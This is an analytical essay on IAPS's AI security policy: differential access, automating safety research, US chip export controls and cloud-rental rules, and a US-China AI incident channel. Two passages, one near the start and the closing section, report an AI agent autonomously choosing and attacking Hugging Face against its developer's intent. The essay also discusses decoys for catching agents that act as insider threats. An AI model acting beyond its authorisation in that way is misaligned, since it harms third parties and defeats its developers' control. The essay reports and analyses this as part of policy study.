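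Differential access is IAPS's proposal to shape who can use AI models with strong cyber capabilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. In *Asymmetry by Design*, IAPS named three approaches, from least to most restrictive. Promote Access encourages defenders to take up a tool, Manage Access gives different users different access, and Deny by Default withholds the tool unless someone has a special reason to have it. Even under Deny by Default, IAPS wants developers to give defenders an advantage. Anthropic took a similar approach with Mythos, limiting access through its Project Glasswing.

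The case for this proposal depends on a threat from attackers, but ransomware gangs would justify it even if there were no Chinese attackers. Competitiveness has little to do with the proposal and could even work against it, because the person best placed to fix a flaw in widely used software may be a foreigner. Access alone is also not enough. Jam Kraprayoon, one of the staff who commented on the executive order, pointed out that hospitals have tight budgets and small security teams, so they need tools that suit their work and people to help install them.

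The case for differential automation depends least on an adversary. AI companies increasingly use AI to do AI research, and IAPS wants an effective share of that work to go to safety and security. *After Mythos* called for voluntary commitments of compute, both for traditional safety research, such as studying how models work internally, and for defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. The worry is that automation will speed up the development of powerful models more than it speeds up the work of making them safe. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) treat whether this will happen as an open question in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* and propose ways to measure it.

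Suppose a company spends 10 per cent of its research effort on safety and 90 per cent on capabilities, and AI then makes safety research twice as productive and capabilities research five times as productive. The ratio of safety output to capabilities output falls from 1:9 to 1:22.5. To restore the old ratio, the safety share s must satisfy

2s / (5(1 − s)) = 1/9

which gives s = 5/23, or about 22 per cent. The company has to more than double its safety share just to stay where it was. A foreign rival makes this harder, since a chip that does safety research is not helping the company to stay ahead. Here the recommendation would be easier to carry out without the adversary.

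Some of IAPS's recent work treats the AI system itself, rather than a human attacker, as the adversary. IAPS describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the first known case of an AI system autonomously choosing a target and attacking it from start to finish against its developer's intentions. Another report treats AI agents as possible "insider threats", the security term for people who abuse the access their jobs give them, and recommends decoys to catch agents doing something unauthorised. This is probably IAPS's best translation of safety worries into security language, because officials already know how to deal with disloyal employees and the argument doesn't have to involve China.

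### Objections to the framing

A security framing tends to leave out harms that involve neither an attacker nor an emergency. In its 2025 submission, IAPS mentioned that AI might disrupt the domestic market, but none of its recommendations would help people who lose their jobs. The submission also leaves out discrimination by automated systems. The framing doesn't fully explain these omissions, since the team that became IAPS was already concentrating on catastrophic risks in 2023.

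The national security framing also affects who gets power over AI. In *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), the Stimson Center, a think tank on international security, criticises the general reaction to Mythos rather than IAPS in particular. It argues that export controls and gated releases could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, and could divert money from repairing weak infrastructure. The complaint about infrastructure has less force against IAPS, which wants federal pilots to help hospitals and utilities find their weaknesses. The complaint about concentrated power is harder for IAPS to answer, because its own researchers count that among the three worst risks, yet *After Mythos* would make the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the hub for information about AI risks. IAPS had suggested a larger role for civil society groups in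 an earlier reply to BIS about reporting rules, but its ten proposals of 2026 do not mention them.

A more specific objection to the executive order comes from a proposal published by FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, which points out that the same officials set the classified standard and decide which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch their mistakes. The order also sets no criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which matters a great deal if the government will help choose which defenders get early access. IAPS staff raised similar concerns. Bearman noted that independent evaluators had no apparent role, and Rosen said that confidence in the process would depend on balancing secrecy with transparency and congressional oversight.

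*Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, accepts that the White House underrated advanced AI before Mythos but argues that overreacting could do much more damage. This argument is also about the government's response in general, and it applies only weakly to IAPS's largely voluntary proposals. It would matter more if alarm about one model led to permanent controls that IAPS never asked for.

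One argument for the framing is that officials do act on security reasons. The administration had resisted federal oversight of AI for months before it signed the order and a national security memorandum (Fedasiuk and Parcover, 2026, *Trump's New AI Policies*). According to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), officials showed interest in restraining AI risks after companies with early access warned that Mythos could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. Figures aligned with Silicon Valley then pushed back, and the order that followed was voluntary and mostly about cybersecurity. Security arguments did get a reluctant government to act, but IAPS's papers alone had not been enough, and it took a powerful model and warnings from large companies.

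Policies framed around national security and competitiveness can also support safety work. The 2025 AI Action Plan included research on interpretability, control and robustness, which IAPS staff welcomed. But a policy that depends on one administration's priorities can be dropped when those priorities change, and a security argument addressed to the US government is of little use when the danger comes from that government.

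Perhaps the most serious objection is that talk of a race helps to cause one. Conitzer (2026) uses game theory in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* to analyse whether to let AI systems start designing better AI systems when another party faces the same choice. An example with invented numbers shows why beliefs about the other side matter. Two states each get 3 if both wait and 1 if both start. A state that starts alone gets 2, and a state that waits while the other starts gets 0. If p is the probability that the other state waits, waiting is worth 3p on average and starting is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Waiting is better only if p is more than one half. An official who keeps hearing that China is advancing rapidly may put p below one half, and so start a race that both states would have preferred to avoid.

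If starting alone were worth 4 instead of 2, each state would do better to start, regardless of what it believed about the other. Rhetoric would then make no difference, and only an agreement that both sides could verify would keep them from starting. Nobody knows which set of numbers is more realistic, and Conitzer argues that we lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. If beliefs do matter, IAPS is influencing them in both directions, because its warnings about Chinese progress make restraint look naive, while its proposals for talks with Beijing could make restraint look more reasonable.

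## Withholding chips from China while talking to it

IAPS wants the United States to keep its best AI chips from China. It also wants the two governments to warn each other when an AI system does something dangerous. The United States can do both, but each effort may make the other harder. Beijing may not want to share warnings with a government that is holding back China's AI industry, and Washington may loosen its chip controls to keep Beijing talking.

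The argument for withholding chips holds only if compute still largely determines how capable a country's AI is, controls can keep compute from China, and a larger American lead makes a catastrophe less likely rather than merely weakening China.

### How much compute decides

In *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, IAPS compares compute to oil and steel, which are also scarce, controllable and useful to armies. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) had already argued that governments can use compute to govern AI, because chips are easier to detect and count than data or algorithms, and because only a few firms can make the best ones.

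AI companies need compute to run models as well as to train them. In its March 2025 submission, IAPS cited an estimate that they spend 60 to 80 per cent of their compute on deployment, and argued that controls would force Chinese companies to choose between serving customers and doing research. Suppose a company uses 70 of its 100 units of compute to serve customers and the other 30 for research. If controls cut its compute by a fifth, to 80 units, and it keeps every customer, its research compute falls by two thirds, to 10 units.

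The obvious counterexample is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models came close to the American frontier around the start of 2025. IAPS blamed "insufficient controls established in 2022", and it was at least partly right. The 2022 rules limited how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia designed the H800, which exchanged data more slowly, and sold it to China legally until BIS tightened the rules a year later. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. But the company also found ways to get more out of each chip, which no export rule could have prevented.

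If weak early controls were the main cause, Chinese models should fall further behind as those older chips age. There is little sign of that so far. IAPS put the gap at about six months in 2025. The America First Policy Institute's estimate is three months for open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese.

These gaps are surprisingly small given how much more compute the United States has. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of US technology controls, starts from a ratio of roughly six to one. If Chinese compute doubled every year, China would need more than two and a half years to reach the present American level. Compute still matters, but the best models are evidently much closer together than the national totals would imply. One developer may get a large share of its country's chips, and methods spread quickly. A company can also train its model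 on the outputs of a stronger one. IAPS considers this practice, called distillation, enough of a problem to have published a memo on it.

### Smuggled, licensed and rented chips

Defenders of the controls can reply that nobody has really tested them, because Chinese developers have kept getting American compute, partly through smuggling. IAPS's June 2025 report with CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. No official count exists, so the estimate is inferred from public evidence. The range is too wide to show whether the controls were working rather well or leaking badly.

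The US government has also allowed some sales. In March 2025 IAPS asked BIS to control the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules on sales to China. The H20 has only about a seventh of the processing performance of Nvidia's H200, but its fast memory makes it good at running finished models, so it mattered to the argument about deployment. The administration began requiring licences for the H20 that April, reversed itself in July, and in January 2026 issued rules that allowed some sales of the H200 itself. IAPS now recommends limiting H200 licences, a much weaker restriction than the one it wanted in 2025.

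It is hard to control who gets a chip once it is in China. Reuters found that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close ties to the Chinese military, bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier in October 2026, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). The university has been on the US trade blacklist since 2001. Two chips make no military difference, but the purchase suggests that a blacklist does little to stop resale inside China.

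The third route, renting, doesn't require any chips to enter China. According to IAPS, Chinese developers already rent frontier-scale American compute from cloud companies outside China. CSET's earlier *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* advised against restricting US cloud companies, partly because few Chinese customers were likely to want access while the gap between Chinese and foreign compute was small. Successful chip controls widen that gap, which makes renting more attractive.

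IAPS recommended that BIS publish a rule on cloud compute, and proposed an escalation framework for tightening policy on it. BIS published such a rule in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it works as follows:

- Sellers need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.
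- Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. Linked data centres count together.
- Data centres that already provide this much must get a licence within 90 days, or by 17 February 2027.
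- Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because of the risk that buyers will divert the chips.

The threshold is low, since companies train frontier models on many times that number of chips. The word "know" is the weak point, because a seller may not know that a Chinese company is renting through an intermediary.

The rule attaches its conditions to the chips because BIS does not regard cloud services as exports, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 in January 2026, would let BIS regulate remote access itself and punish violations. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the aim but objects that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. As of mid-November, only the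 House had passed the bill.

Without the act, the controls probably have a large gap. Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent computing power inside the United States instead. The November rule seems to leave that option open, because chips in US data centres have not been exported.

### An agency that held back

The rule followed months of delay. President Trump had approved action in May, in August and on 5 November 2026 against companies suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had not carried it out, according to an Axios story that AI Policy Daily summarised. Much of the dispute concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents compute to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting chips. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted Lutnick,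 who warned that the controls would start a trade war. A Commerce spokesperson denied the confrontation.

Commerce and the Justice Department said in a joint statement that they had been pursuing Megaspeed for some time. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and that its agents had inspected the company with the Singapore police. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

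The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then took the unusual step of announcing, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written its rule. On 23 November, Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities.

This is awkward for IAPS's theory of change. The institute has long argued, probably correctly, that BIS needs more money and staff. But more inspectors would not have helped much if the head of the department did not want to act even after the president had agreed.

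### What a larger lead would be for

If controls did work, they would slow China down. People worried about catastrophic risk need a further reason to want that, and Rhodium Group describes the one given by Anthropic and many China hawks. AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help. If this is dangerous enough that American companies ought to slow down, they can do so only if China slows down too. On this view, a lead gives the leader time to work on safety.

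The weakness of this argument is that export rules don't require anyone to use the time that way. An American company a year ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of an American rival, and both could use the extra year to go faster. The safety case for export controls therefore depends on a second policy that restrains American developers, but IAPS's federal proposals for those developers are still mostly voluntary.

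Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, made the opposite case. He argued that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips, while sales would keep it dependent on American ones. Rhodium Group estimated how much compute the United States would have for each unit available to Chinese firms:

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip-making grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
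|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms rent compute through US cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement and no H200 licences | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If Chinese factories develop at the same speed under both policies, strict enforcement gives a larger lead whether that speed is fast or slow. But if Huang was right that strictness itself makes them develop quickly, the proper comparison for 2030 is between strict enforcement with fast growth and loose enforcement with slow growth, and the ratio is five to one in both. The large advantage that controls gave in 2027 would be gone by 2030. Someone who expects the dangerous period to come before then could still think strict enforcement worthwhile.

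A lead in compute would not stop Chinese models from spreading, either. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that those models also run on American chips and cloud services. This is a bigger problem for the competitiveness framing than for arguments about catastrophe, which concern the most powerful models rather than the most popular ones.

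### A channel for AI incidents

IAPS's work on talks with China starts instead from the premise that some accidents would harm both countries. Karson Elmgren, who took over the institute's international team from Oliver Guest, went to China about two weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a trip to discuss the loss of human control over AI.

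After the Beijing summit, Elmgren and Koh argued in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the existing lines between the two governments would be too slow in an AI emergency. The telephone link between the defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and the person who answers may not understand the technical problem. They proposed a voluntary channel run by civilian agencies. The State Department might run the American side with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and the foreign ministry might run the Chinese side with the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator.

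Their examples of incidents include an autonomous system malfunctioning, criminals stealing model weights, and a compromised AI system attacking infrastructure in several countries. They left out attacks by one state on another and slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse. The channel would carry technical facts without arguments about blame.

Bessent put a similar idea to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. Within a week, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). They do not yet use the same term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an American statement about "SI incidents", from Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and a Chinese one about "AI incidents".

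IAPS followed the plan for a notification mechanism with a memo on how to get it running quickly. The memo recommends a standard text template for reporting serious incidents, describes who should receive the reports, and gives examples of when to use the channel. A template is probably the right place to start, because officials can translate a form with fixed fields in minutes and can agree on its wording before an incident frightens anyone. On 10 November Bessent was still describing the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

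IAPS has also proposed regular meetings, because the U.S. and China cannot settle what counts as an incident through a form. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren suggest using the meetings to agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set up the notification procedures, and review past incidents. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists.

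Godek and Elmgren take as their model the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude from it that such talks can last if they are regular and narrow and if both sides gain something. The agreement is more than 25 years old, but China suspended the talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. They later resumed, and the South China Morning Post has reported on a round in Qingdao. The precedent is good evidence that a dialogue can recover from a crisis, but not that it will be available during one.

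### Whether denial spoils the talks

According to a summary in the newsletter aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University objects that the harder each side seeks security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become unless they share some guardrails. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, also warns that competition could overshadow the dialogue unless both governments bring their policies closer to their stated aims.

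The usual reply is that hostile governments need a way to talk more than friendly ones do. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, when each had missiles pointed at the other. Reporting accidents takes little trust, because a government benefits from a warning even if it dislikes the sender. The United States and China also seem to fear some of the same accidents. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, Xi has called for measures to "forestall loss of control". China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

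Channels between Washington and Beijing have a worse record than the Soviet hotline. According to Elmgren and Koh, Chinese officials didn't answer American calls after the bombing of China's Belgrade embassy in 1999 and the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. The defence link also went unused during Pelosi's visit and again in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. This supports the worry that China refuses to talk as a punishment, though none of the four disputes was about chips.

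A more direct test came on November 19, 2026, when the cloud rule took effect on the same day that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The two leaders still agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, although neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The restrictions did not stop the leaders from agreeing, but they may still make officials on both sides less frank, and the leaders' promises are too vague to show whether they have.

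So far, diplomacy may have weakened the controls more than the controls have hurt diplomacy. If Trump's explanation of the delay at Commerce was right, concern for good relations with China held up a crackdown he had approved. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted rare earth exports in response to American tariffs. Elmgren and Koh worry that Beijing will ask for concessions in return for joining a channel, and looser chip controls are the obvious request.

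Negotiators can reduce this risk by keeping the subjects apart. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend leaving export controls out of the AI talks in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Bessent left them out in September, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. That should be enough for a warning channel. Chips would be much harder to keep out of an agreement to limit AI development, because each side would have to count the other's.

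### When a lead invites sabotage

A state that fears falling hopelessly behind in AI might attack its rival's data centres. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made this idea prominent in 2025 under the name "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They argued that the threat of sabotage could deter any state from racing alone to superintelligence, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters a nuclear attack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney's memo for IAPS, reviews the writing on MAIM and assesses what would shape such deterrence.

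A simple model shows how a growing lead enters into it. Let p be the chance that the leading state, if left alone, gains a decisive advantage, and L the loss this would cause the state behind. Let s be the chance that sabotage prevents it, and C the expected cost of sabotage, including retaliation. The state behind does better to attack if

p × s × L > C

With invented values of 100 for L, 20 for C and one half for s, sabotage is worthwhile once p is above 0.4. If stricter chip controls raise p from 0.3 to 0.6, a state that was waiting now has a reason to attack.

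The leader can respond by making its data centres harder to damage. If s falls to 0.3, the left side of the inequality falls to 18 and waiting is better again. The most dangerous time is therefore when the lead already looks decisive but the data centres are still vulnerable. This means IAPS's security work matters for more than preventing theft, but a desperate government whose hackers can no longer get in might either give up or consider missiles.

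The incident channel would help with one version of this danger. Suppose an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company on its own initiative, as OpenAI's did with Hugging Face. Chinese officials might mistake the break-in for the start of an attack, and a quick technical message could persuade them otherwise. The channel would do less about a deliberate race, because Elmgren and Koh leave hostile acts by states to other mechanisms. None of the proposed dialogue's four purposes is to negotiate limits on how fast either country builds more powerful AI, either.
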